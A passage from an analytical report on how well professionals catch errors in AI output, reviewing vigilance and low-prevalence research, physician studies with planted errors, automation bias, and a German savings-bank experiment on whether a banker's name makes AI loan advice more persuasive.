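Unlike Lijo's reviewer, people generally search less well on the fiftieth draft than on the first. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces 75 years of research back to experiments Mackworth published in 1948, which found that people became less likely to detect brief signals the longer they kept watch.

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the share of targets missed. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to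 tell targets from other objects did not clearly change. Radiologists and security officers showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true average may be below 1.8 standard deviations.

Some of this reluctance is sensible because it keeps the spoil rate down, but it is harmful where a missed error is far worse than a false alarm, as in cancer screening.

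One rough way to add rarity to Lijo's model is to let κ rise as errors become less common. Suppose an AI's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, but finding an error then takes 10 minutes on average instead of 5 because reviewers expect errors less. For a reviewer who weighs the full loss, the threshold doubles to 1.7%, and so does the share of drafts that go out with an error. The client would be worse off with the more accurate AI. The doubling of κ is invented, and nobody knows how much κ would rise in a law office.

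Laboratory studies could exaggerate the problem, because participants in many of them learn after every trial whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger bias in studies that gave this feedback. When targets are rare, the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Professionals reviewing AI drafts seldom get such immediate feedback.

Mind wandering may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people each search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times. After a quarter of the searches, participants said whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when targets were rare. People whose minds had wandered also took longer to decide that no target was there. A long review time in a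 company's log is therefore weak evidence of a careful review, because the log records how long a file was open, not how long the reviewer paid attention.

Reviewers seem to look somewhat harder when they have more at stake. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the tendency to miss rare targets, which is consistent with this. Adding a second reviewer may help less than hoped. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) notes that people who all see few targets can develop the same bias and make the same mistakes.

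Looking for a T among Ls is also very different from judging a retirement plan. The findings probably apply better to repetitive checks, such as comparing figures with a set of accounts, than to deciding whether the advice suits the client.

### Testing the model on people

Lijo's formulas assume that each draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer decides in advance how long to check. If the reviewer instead stops as soon as they find an error, the share of drafts that go out wrong is still fairly steady, falling from 0.84% when the AI errs 2% of the time to 0.60% when it errs 30% of the time. With a different search curve, however, checking time no longer follows the logarithm of the error rate.

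When the AI reviewer knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of reviews, although the formulas predict that effort changes gradually. It switched from none to nine somewhere between error rates of 2% and 5%, close to the 4.5% at which a full check became worthwhile under the costs in its instructions. Nine lookups caught every planted error, whereas an exponential search always misses a few. The experiment therefore could not test Lijo's most surprising prediction, that a better AI leaves the number of escaped errors unchanged.

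There is little data on how much people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). About three-quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they checked AI output at least some of the time. But people who say they check may spend only ten seconds on it, and the survey did not measure how many errors they found. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake. This suggests that stakes affect how much people rely on AI, but it does not show that people check the advice for longer when stakes are higher.

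A proper test would give professionals drafts with a known error rate and tell them the rate. The researchers would vary both the error rate and the penalty for a missed error, record checking times, and have an auditor count the remaining errors without knowing which group a draft came from. If Lijo is right, each tenfold fall in the error rate should cut checking time by the same number of minutes (about 11.5 if κ is 5), as long as checking is still worthwhile. If the extension to shared losses is right, reviewers facing a smaller penalty should check less and leave more errors, even though they know the error rate. If more errors remained after checking as the AI's error rate fell, with the penalty unchanged, fading attention would be a more likely explanation than weak incentives.

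## How often professionals catch AI errors

To measure how often professionals catch AI errors, researchers have to know where the errors are, and the simplest way is to plant them. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in messages to patients. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The AI drafts a reply to a patient's question, and a clinician can send it, edit it or write a new one.

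### Messages with planted errors

The researchers asked 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area to review and edit 18 drafts, four of which contained a serious error. One draft had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses to a parent whose child had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

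*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary by the PcMED Project, reports how often 20 physicians caught four errors in AI-generated responses. The average physician missed two-thirds of them. At least 13 physicians missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the problem involving the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each flawed draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited each draft without correcting the error. A hospital that treated edits as proof of review would have counted those messages as properly checked. Of the physicians, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

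Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, point out that the physicians caught errors of omission and wrong statements at roughly the same rate, between a quarter and a third, although omissions ought to be harder to catch. One reason may be that each draft came with the patient's own message, which gave the doctor all the information needed to see what the reply lacked, whereas a lawyer looking for a missing precedent has no such reference. The comparison is also weak because there were so few planted errors.

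Clinicians may miss more conditions when the AI withholds its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 259 clinicians in which the AI withheld some of its predictions. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, cases where clinicians missed a condition the patient had. Perhaps some clinicians took a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong.

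### Wrong advice for doctors trained to question it

The Baltimore result might only show that busy doctors don't know how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

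Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult their usual reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half of the physicians got the recommendations as ChatGPT had written them. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians then graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

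Physicians given error-free AI advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases among physicians given error-free advice and 76.1% among those given flawed advice.

These averages understate the harm from flawed advice, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on sound advice, the second group was right in only about 62% of the flawed cases (the average of 90.5 and 61.7 is 76.1). NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those correct answers probably came from physicians who never saw the wrong recommendation. If the remaining 30% did as well as the group with error-free advice, physicians who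 read a wrong recommendation were right about half the time.

Half is still better than the 33% in the message experiment. The difference in tasks may partly explain the gap. The physicians in Pakistan had to write out a diagnosis and the evidence for and against it, and consulting the AI was optional. Those in Baltimore started from a finished reply, so they could complete the task without working out their own answer. But the errors, the time available and the participants also differed, so this explanation needs a direct test.

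The trial shows that training like the 20-hour course is not enough to make doctors catch AI errors reliably. It can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also doesn't show that doctors with a fallible AI do worse than doctors without one, because the comparison group had an AI that made no planted errors.

### Other tasks, other rates

Three more studies help show how much catch rates vary. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject AI diagnoses and recommendations for short fictional cases. *CARE* (2026) tested a tool that flags possible errors in medical summaries, and also measured how many omissions three clinicians found. In a study by Shen and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues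 cite, 12 radiologists looked for missing words.

| Reviewers | What they checked | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 20 primary care physicians | AI-drafted messages to patients | About 33% |
| 59 nurses and 9 physicians (Choudhury and colleagues) | AI diagnoses and recommendations | 50% (rejected, not necessarily corrected) |
| 3 clinicians (*CARE*) | Omissions from medical summaries, with the source document alongside | 50% |
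| 22 AI-trained physicians | AI diagnoses of written cases | About 62% (estimated as above) |
| 12 radiologists | Missing words that a reader can detect from the text itself | 62% on average, from 42% to 92% |

In every row, a large share of the errors got through, even though the participants knew they were there to judge the output. The rows measure slightly different things, so ranking the professions would be meaningless. All of the reviewers work in health care, and a financial adviser checking a draft plan could do better or worse.

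Although the radiologists were all doing the same job, the worst would leave 58% of such errors in a patient's report and the best only 8%. Fox and colleagues consider catching these errors easier than noticing that a whole fact is absent, because a missing word can leave a sentence that reads oddly.

Fox and colleagues also list accuracy scores of 81% and 69% for two physicians who checked texts from MEDEC, a collection of clinical texts that are either correct or contain one wrong statement. Accuracy counts correct texts passed as well as errors caught. If half the texts contained an error, a physician who caught only 40% of the errors and raised no false alarms would score 70%. Accuracy figures like these often appear in discussions of human review and can make reviewers look much better at catching errors than they are.

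A different weakness of automated reviewers is that they often fail to detect omissions. Fox and colleagues had language models score pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error. The eight setups they compared gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. An AI checker should therefore help a hospital's doctors much more with false statements than with missing ones.

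### When the patients' recoveries contradict the AI

A professional who can't see the error in a single output might still notice that the system's advice keeps turning out badly. Vinas, Blanco and Matute tested this in two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026). The experiments involved over 200 physicians in total, according to the OECD's *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making* (2026).

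In the first experiment, 105 physicians treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as barely sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because, in both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

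Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. If they had treated the second group as often as the first, each physician would have seen about five more recoveries among the 60 patients.

Following the label also made it harder for physicians to notice that it was wrong. An average physician treated about 27 "highly sensitive" patients and saw about 19 recover, but treated only about 17 "barely sensitive" patients and saw 12 recover. The recovery rate was the same, but a person who remembers successes rather than calculating rates will think the drug works better in the first group. Consistent with this, physicians who gave the drug to more of the "barely sensitive" patients rated it as more effective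 for that group.

In the second experiment, the drug did not work for anyone, but the physicians again trusted the labels and failed to realise this.

Because the disease was invented, the physicians couldn't use medical knowledge to check the AI, which is a serious limitation. In a hospital, a doctor might know from a patient's kidney function that a label was implausible. But people who argue for human oversight often expect professionals to notice a faulty system through experience. These physicians saw an outcome after every decision and had no other patients to distract them and nothing else to learn, yet most still didn't realize the AI was faulty. Doctors whose patients take months to recover, or go to another clinic, get much less feedback.

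In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) showed 32 physicians 12 invented cases of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, with results from a simulated clinical trial and predictions from a simulated AI model. When the AI disagreed with the trial, the more respected source, most physicians moved towards the treatment that the AI supported, often before reading anything about how its makers had trained or tested it. After reading about the model's quality, they rated it more reliable, but most could not describe how its makers had validated it.

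Hussain and colleagues interpret this as a tendency towards automation bias, which is plausible but not certain. In eight of the 12 cases, the patient would not have qualified for the trial, so physicians could reasonably give more weight to a prediction for that patient than to the trial's average result. Following the AI is harder to defend in four of those eight cases, because the model's training data did not include similar patients either. The study had no correct treatment to compare decisions against, so it gives no catch rate, but it does show that physicians followed a model while knowing little about it.

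### Correct advice overruled

Few experiments measure the spoil rate. Choudhury and colleagues' experiment is useful because it measured how the same people responded to both wrong and correct recommendations. Each participant saw 21 cases, 11 with wrong recommendations and 10 with correct ones. After every decision, they learned whether the AI had been right and gained or lost 10 points.

Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16.5%). That acceptance rate for wrong recommendations is high, given that the AI was wrong more often than right and participants received feedback every time. They trusted the wrong recommendations less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so a reviewer can apparently doubt an output and still approve it.

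Suppose that every rejected recommendation that was wrong led to the right treatment, and every rejected recommendation that was correct led to a wrong one. The catch rate d is then 50% and the spoil rate f is 16.5%. Review lowers the error rate only if the AI is wrong more often than

**f/(d + f) = 0.165/0.665 ≈ 25%**

Review would cut this AI's error rate from 52% to about 34%. If an AI were wrong 10% of the time, the same reviewers would raise the error rate to almost 20%.

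Both assumptions are too simple. A nurse who rejects a correct diagnosis may ask a doctor who reaches the same one, and a nurse who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. The researchers also counted 50 missing answers as rejections. Even if all 50 were for correct recommendations, which would lower the spoil rate the most, participants would have rejected about 10% of the correct recommendations they answered. The break-even point would then be about 16%, still well above the error rate that most buyers would accept in a medical product. If people knew the AI was usually right, they would probably reject fewer recommendations, whether correct or wrong.

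Physicians appeared to do much better in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), where they ranked outputs by how willing they would be to rely on them. For a system built on OpenAI's o3 model, they trusted 23.9% of the incorrect outputs and distrusted 4.6% of the correct ones. If this meant that they would correct 76.1% of errors and spoil 4.6% of correct outputs, review would reduce errors overall whenever the AI was wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the 4.6% represents only five outputs, and the physicians were ranking outputs rather than making treatment decisions. A poor answer is also easier to spot when ranking several, and most intermediaries receive only one draft.

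*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies. Ten described clinicians relying too much on the AI or being swayed by it, sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Others reported that clinicians dismissed alerts, or lost trust sharply after seeing an error even though the system was performing as expected. If a clinician responds to one bad output by overruling the next ten good ones, an average over the whole study would hide that temporary rise in wrongly rejected outputs.

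In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Missed errors and wrong overrides help explain why. To beat a good AI, people have to know when they are right and it is wrong, and in these experiments they often didn't.

### Where review removes most of the errors

Human review can also catch most errors. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider health care, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. If reviewers introduced no new errors, they removed about 88% of the original ones, a far higher rate than in any row of the table above.

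The figure covers human review in general, so people other than doctors may have made some of the corrections. It is still good evidence that people can correct faulty machine output. This is partly because speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, and someone who was present can remember what was said. Errors were also common enough that reviewers had no reason to expect a clean draft.

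Newer tools, often called AI scribes, listen to a consultation and write a summary instead of a transcript. Their mistakes can be harder to notice because the summary reads well. Fox and colleagues audited three commercial scribes and found that two described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. The doctor who took the call is much better placed to spot this mistake than a lawyer reading an unfamiliar precedent or an adviser who met the client once, but has to read the note to do so.

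*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of British general practitioners in which 57% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they corrected errors often or almost always. Doctors therefore catch some errors, but the survey can't measure what share they catch, because nobody can report the errors they missed.

### What changes in daily practice

The physicians in the message experiment had to review every draft, but in a real clinic they can ignore them. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes several trials in working clinics where staff initially used 12% to 20% of the drafts. In one trial, clinicians sent only 2.6% of drafts with few or no edits. A later study of 75 health professionals in New York, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider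 Communication* (2025), found similarly low use, at 19.4%.

Discarding a draft prevents any error in it from reaching the patient, so clinics may be safer than the experiment suggests. But a clinician who discards a draft hasn't necessarily noticed an error. Hu and colleagues report complaints about tone and relevance as well as accuracy. Clinicians may also use drafts mainly for simple requests, which the AI handles well. The drafts they send would then contain fewer errors than those they discard, even if they never corrected anything.

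Edits are just as hard to interpret. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied 31 physicians who tried an AI scribe at the University of California, Davis. The average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Only 14.9% of the notes with editing data were left unedited, although physicians found no problems in 68% of the notes they rated, so some of the edits were probably stylistic. A physician who changes more words than a colleague may be more careful, or may just prefer a different writing style.

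Serious errors are also much rarer in practice than in the experiments. Biro and colleagues planted errors in 22% of the drafts, and in the Pakistan trial half of one group's cases contained planted errors. The rate in Choudhury and colleagues' study was 52%. At Davis, physicians found a potentially serious error in 5.3% of the 356 notes they rated. People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, so catch rates from the experiments could be too high for ordinary work. The true error rate at Davis could be higher than 5.3%, because the physicians were rating drafts about their own patients and could count only the errors they noticed.

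Doctors may, however, catch more errors in practice than in a simulation. They may be more careful when a real patient could be harmed. They also have that patient's records and may have known the patient for years. But real doctors have other patients waiting, and participants in a simulation know that a researcher is watching. It is unclear which of these effects is larger.

Researchers who plant errors also choose mistakes that nearly everyone would call mistakes, but in real work clinicians often disagree about what counts as one. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether an automated checker's warnings were genuine. In another study they cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The gap could mean that the clinicians missed about three-quarters of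 the flawed notes, or that most of the automated warnings were too picky. A hospital would have to settle such disagreements before it could calculate a catch rate from its own records.

The way a test sample is chosen can also distort the error rate. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician examined 100 drafts from Stanford's clinics and found errors in 57. The researchers had deliberately taken half of the sample from drafts that an automated checker had flagged, so 57% is not the error rate for a typical day's drafts.

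### One catch rate in the formula

With those cautions, the 33% from the message experiment can give a rough idea of what review achieves. Hu and colleagues describe a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients, in which about 7% of GPT-4's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. At that rate, 70 of every 1,000 drafts would be dangerous. Physicians who caught 33% of those would correct about 23 and send the other 47, so the rate of dangerous messages would fall from 7% to 4.7%.

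This assumes that physicians never make a safe draft dangerous. Biro and colleagues mainly studied whether physicians would fix errors, so they don't report how often physicians introduced them. Review would stop being useful if physicians made more than 2.5% of the safe drafts dangerous. Physicians who are lightly editing a message probably do that much less often. Review therefore most likely helps with this task, but two-thirds of the dangerous drafts still get through.

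If clinicians used only a fifth of the drafts, and chose them without regard to safety, about nine dangerous ones would reach patients instead of 47. That drop would come from using the AI less, not from checking it better. The other 800 patients would get replies that clinicians wrote themselves, which could also contain mistakes.

GPT-4 is also an old model. Current ones probably write fewer dangerous drafts, which would leave physicians even less room for spoiling safe ones.

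## What a human name adds to AI advice

An intermediary can affect clients without correcting the AI's advice, because people may follow advice more readily when they think a professional endorses it. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested this at one of Germany's largest savings banks, and is the closest thing to a direct test of placing an adviser between an AI system and bank customers. It measured how the bankers changed the advice and what customers did with it.

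The bank was considering whether to let customers invest in personal loans. The investor earns interest if the borrower repays and loses the money if the borrower defaults.

### Twenty-seven bankers and a loan model

The researchers trained a neural network on about a million past loans from an online lending platform. The network used seven facts about each loan, such as the interest rate and the borrower's income, to predict whether the borrower would default, and it was right for 73% of the loans held back for testing. It turned each prediction into a risk rating on a seven-point scale and a recommendation to invest or not.

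Twenty-seven bankers then judged ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24. For each loan, the banker gave a risk rating and a recommendation, then saw the AI's risk rating and answered again. The researchers withheld the AI's recommendation so that the bankers couldn't copy it. Two of each banker's recommendations were chosen at random, and the banker earned €10 for each one that was correct.

The bankers agreed with the AI's recommendation about 58% of the time before they saw its rating and 70% afterwards. Seeing the rating also made them more accurate, as Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported in an early talk with the same title. But the bankers' final recommendations were still 3 percentage points less accurate than the AI's, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). These results give no evidence that the bankers improved on the AI.

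Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say did not compromise the advice. In HEC Paris' press release, *Adding a human touch makes the AI financial advice more persuasive* (2025), Cathy Yang makes the stronger claim that a banker "preserves the quality of advice." A non-significant difference with 27 bankers can't establish that quality was preserved. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the p-value, runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 2.

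The bankers also changed many more recommendations than the small average difference suggests. They disagreed with the AI on 30% of the judgments, or about 81. Each recommendation was a yes or a no, so exactly one side was right in each disagreement. For accuracy to end up 3 points lower, the bankers must have corrected roughly 36 wrong recommendations and spoiled roughly 45 right ones. If the AI was right on 70% of all the judgments, the bankers corrected about 45% of its wrong recommendations (the catch rate) and spoiled about 24% of its right ones (the spoil rate). At that error rate, review helps only if the catch rate is at least 2.3 times the spoil rate, and here it was about 1.9 times.

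Some of these "errors" were bad luck, since a sensible loan can still default. The bankers also spent only about ten minutes on all 20 answers. In other ways, the conditions were more favorable than in most real reviews. The bankers formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, their pay depended on accuracy, and they earned no commission. A banker who gains from selling loans might do worse.

### The same advice under two labels

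In October and November 2021, the researchers approached customers in two of the bank's branches, and the analysis included 130 of them. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, then saw advice and decided again. At least one in ten participants would receive the real outcome of one of their decisions.

The researchers randomly assigned customers to three groups. The first saw the AI's advice. The second saw the bankers' advice and read that it came from a manager at their bank who had worked with an AI and had the final say. The third saw the same bankers' advice with no mention of AI. No customer met the manager. The bankers' advice for each loan was their most common answer, which is likely to be less erratic than a single banker's advice.

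On four of the ten loans, the AI and the bankers gave the same risk rating and recommendation, so the first two groups saw identical advice under different labels.

| Decisions that matched the advice | Before seeing it | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 68.9% | 68.3% |
| Bank manager working with AI | 65.5% | 79.2% |

The AI's advice had practically no net effect on these decisions. Customers moved their own risk ratings slightly closer to the AI's, but not enough to change what they did with the money. The bank manager's advice raised agreement by almost 14 points. After adjusting for differences between customers, Yang and colleagues estimate that naming the manager made people 15.5 points more likely to follow the advice, with a margin of error of about nine points.

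Some of this effect may have come from differences in how the advisers were described. Customers read that the bank manager's pay gave the manager "no incentive to mislead you," but they read no equivalent statement about the AI. The estimate therefore combines the effect of a human adviser with the effect of a reassuring statement about commissions.

### Why customers followed the banker

The belief that a person and a machine do better together doesn't explain why customers trusted the manager's advice. If it did, the third group, who didn't know about the machine, should have followed the advice less than customers who did. They followed it about 5 points more, though this difference was not significant.

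A simpler explanation may be that customers think bankers know more than AI systems. MIT IDE's *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI* describes research in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent. To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in 2024 with the same ten loans and analysed the answers of 87 German speakers. This time they dropped the promise about pay, gave both groups identical advice on every loan, and told both that it was right about 70% of the time. Naming the bank adviser still increased the share of decisions that followed the advice by 7.1 percentage points.

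Before learning who their adviser was, the participants guessed how often each kind would be right, on average 65% of the time for a banker, 69% for an AI and 76% for a banker using an AI. These guesses did not predict who followed the advice, and leaving them out of the analysis barely changed the result. A belief in better advice is therefore probably not the main reason, although a sample of 87 people can't rule out a smaller role.

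Yang and colleagues favor emotional trust as the explanation. They measured it by asking, for example, whether participants felt comfortable relying on the adviser. Participants with more emotional trust followed the advice more. Among people unsure of their own decisions, the human adviser also inspired more emotional trust.

The evidence that emotional trust explains the label's effect is weaker than the evidence that the effect exists. Across all participants, emotional trust was not significantly higher for the human adviser. Accounting for it reduced the label's effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, so most of the effect remains unexplained. Participants also rated their trust after making their decisions, and they may have reported feeling comfortable with an adviser because they had just followed the advice. In their 2023 talk, Li and colleagues had credited a different cause, the social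 influence of bankers, based on another online experiment with 300 people.

Comfort might help a nervous investor accept a sensible warning, but social influence could be closer to the pressure in the dice experiments, where people chose the worse die because they felt awkward refusing the adviser.

### What the customers earned

Yang and colleagues report that customers advised by the manager with AI had payoffs 44.92% higher than those advised by the AI alone. The gain in euros was much smaller, because the estimate uses the logarithm of the payoff plus one, which gives heavy weight to outcomes of zero. A customer who funds a loan that defaults has €0 left, so the logarithm is 0. For a customer who keeps the €100, it is 4.6. If the label leads eight more customers in every hundred to avoid a defaulting loan, the average logarithm rises by 0.37, which converts to a 45% increase, while the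 average payoff rises by €8.

The gain also comes from a favourable set of loans. The analysis can separate the effect of the label from that of the advice only on the four loans where both groups saw the same advice, and that advice was always right. Two of the borrowers repaid and two defaulted. The label had a clear effect on payoffs only for risky loans, so customers gained because they were more willing to heed two correct warnings.

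Over all ten loans, the advice looks less valuable. Under the experiment's payoff rule, a customer who always followed the AI would have averaged about €107 per loan, and one who always followed the bankers would have averaged €111. Customers' own choices averaged €115 before they saw any advice. Afterwards, the average across all three groups was €111.

The advice did worse than the customers' own choices largely because of a five-year business loan at 18.25% interest. The AI and the bankers both advised against it, but the borrower repaid, and €100 invested in it would have grown to €231. If the borrower had defaulted, the advice would have looked better than the customers' choices, so ten loans are too few to show either that the advice was bad in general or that human involvement makes customers richer.

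The bankers deserve some credit for their €4 advantage over the AI. They reversed its recommendation on two loans, one correctly and one wrongly, so the bankers and the AI were each right on seven loans out of ten. The advantage arose because the loan the bankers approved against the AI's advice paid more than the one they rejected.

### When the advice is wrong

Suppose that 30% of recommendations are wrong, as they were for these ten loans, and that customers follow right and wrong advice at the rates in the table above.

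| Per 100 recommendations | AI | Bank manager working with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 47.8 | 55.4 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20.5 | 23.8 |
| Customer decisions that turn out wrong | 42.7 | 38.3 |

The last row combines the wrong advice customers followed and the right advice they ignored. The manager's name leads customers to act on about three more wrong recommendations in every hundred, but also on almost eight more right ones, so they make fewer mistakes overall.

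These figures combine rates from different sets of loans. The 30% comes from all ten loans, while the 68.3% and 79.2% come from the four on which the advice was right. Customers may be harder to persuade when advice is wrong. On the other six loans, which included all three of the AI's mistakes, only about 39% of customers' first choices in the AI group matched the AI's later recommendation. Settling the question would take an experiment that showed customers the same wrong advice under both labels.

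In a choice between two options with equal stakes, extra persuasion helps whenever the advice is right more than half the time. The condition is stricter if bad advice does more damage. If following wrong advice costs k times as much as following right advice gains, persuasion helps only when the error rate is below

**1/(1 + k)**

One of the safer loans in the experiment earned €23 on €100, while a default lost the whole €100. If every loan had these stakes, k would be about 4.3, and adding the manager's name would help customers only if less than 19% of the advice were wrong, so it would hurt them if 30% were wrong.

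A manager who corrects errors can offset this. Because customers follow the manager more often (79.2% against 68.3%), the manager has to cut the share of wrong recommendations by about 14% to keep customers from acting on more of them. In the example, the 30 wrong recommendations would have to fall to fewer than 26, including any the manager introduces. The bankers in the first stage did not achieve such a reduction on average. Customers saw only a description of the manager, so a nominal review would presumably have persuaded them just as much.

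Yang and colleagues recognise this danger, cautioning against applying their results where the AI is unreliable and recommending that firms keep monitoring the quality of the combined advice. Yang is more upbeat in the HEC Paris press release, suggesting that a human in the loop can be "a strategic advantage." That advantage extends to a bank's customers only when the advice is good enough. Bürkner (2026), global chair emeritus of the Boston Consulting Group, also discussed the study in *Commentary by Dr. Hans-Paul Bürkner*, published by the journal Management Science.

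### Clients who prefer the machine

Other experiments cast doubt on whether a human adviser makes advice more persuasive. The most direct challenge is Breuer, Breuer and Renerken's *In Design and Humans we Trust*, which tested automated portfolio advice on people recruited through a German university. Some participants received the software's recommendation from a human adviser on a video call. They reported more trust, as Yang and colleagues would expect, but followed the advice less.

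Breuer and colleagues attribute this to betrayal aversion. People who trust a person also have to worry that the person will let them down, and software can't betray them in the same way. Whatever the reason, the result fits poorly with the emotional-trust explanation, because more trust went with less compliance. Seeing an adviser on a screen may also remind people that somebody is trying to sell them something, while reading a line of text about a bank manager might not.

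Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) compared investment recommendations from ChatGPT and a financial professional in three experiments with 1,176 participants. People followed ChatGPT's recommendations more often and were more satisfied with them. Two other studies found no reluctance to rely on algorithms. In Germann and Merkle's *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing* (2023), young adults could tie their earnings to a human fund manager or an algorithm, and they mostly cared about returns. In Hanaki, Mao and colleagues' *Valuing Algorithms Over Experts* (2024), participants relied on an algorithm's stock forecasts as much as on experts' and would pay more for the algorithm's, even though they were no better. Greubel and colleagues also found human advisers less persuasive than a chatbot in the Bayreuth fund experiment.

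These four studies compare a human with a machine. They don't test a human who passes on a machine's advice. But they do suggest that the German bank's customers, whose decisions barely responded to the AI, were unusual or that attitudes have changed. Those customers took part a year before ChatGPT appeared. In the 2024 online experiment, the estimated effect of the human label was less than half as large, although the two estimates were not significantly different and the later experiment also lacked the promise about pay.

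*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2024 experiment that measured how far people follow an AI's pension advice with no human involved. The researchers asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI-generated portfolio and could revise their choice.

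Of the employees, 81% revised their portfolios. Almost all of those who did moved towards the recommendation, on average covering about half the distance. Choi and colleagues also found that the two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the two recommendations did. A short explanation of the AI's reasoning made no detectable difference. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their returns for a given level of risk.

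The experiment had no human adviser, so it can't show whether one would have raised the 37%. It also measured partial responses to advice, since an employee can move a pension halfway towards a recommendation. The loan experiment could easily miss such responses, because a bank customer who becomes somewhat more doubtful about a loan may still invest the full €100.

An AI may get some of the benefit of a human name without a human involved. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner* describes a study in which people preferred investment advice from their partners to advice from an AI, mainly because they felt their partners cared about them. Giving the AI a name reduced this preference. Partners who used AI were about as persuasive as partners who didn't, much like the bankers.

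A human adviser may matter more when people choose a service than when they decide whether to follow its advice. Merkle's participants followed ChatGPT's advice more readily than the financial professional's, but most picked the professional when they could choose their adviser. A firm could therefore attract customers by advertising its human advisers, even if those customers would have followed the AI just as willingly.

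## When a professional signs without reviewing

A manager's name made the German bank's customers more willing to follow advice, but a firm can print a manager's name on advice that nobody has checked. In a nominal review, a person signs off without checking the work. Critics call this rubber-stamping, or laundering when the name makes a machine's decision look like a person's.

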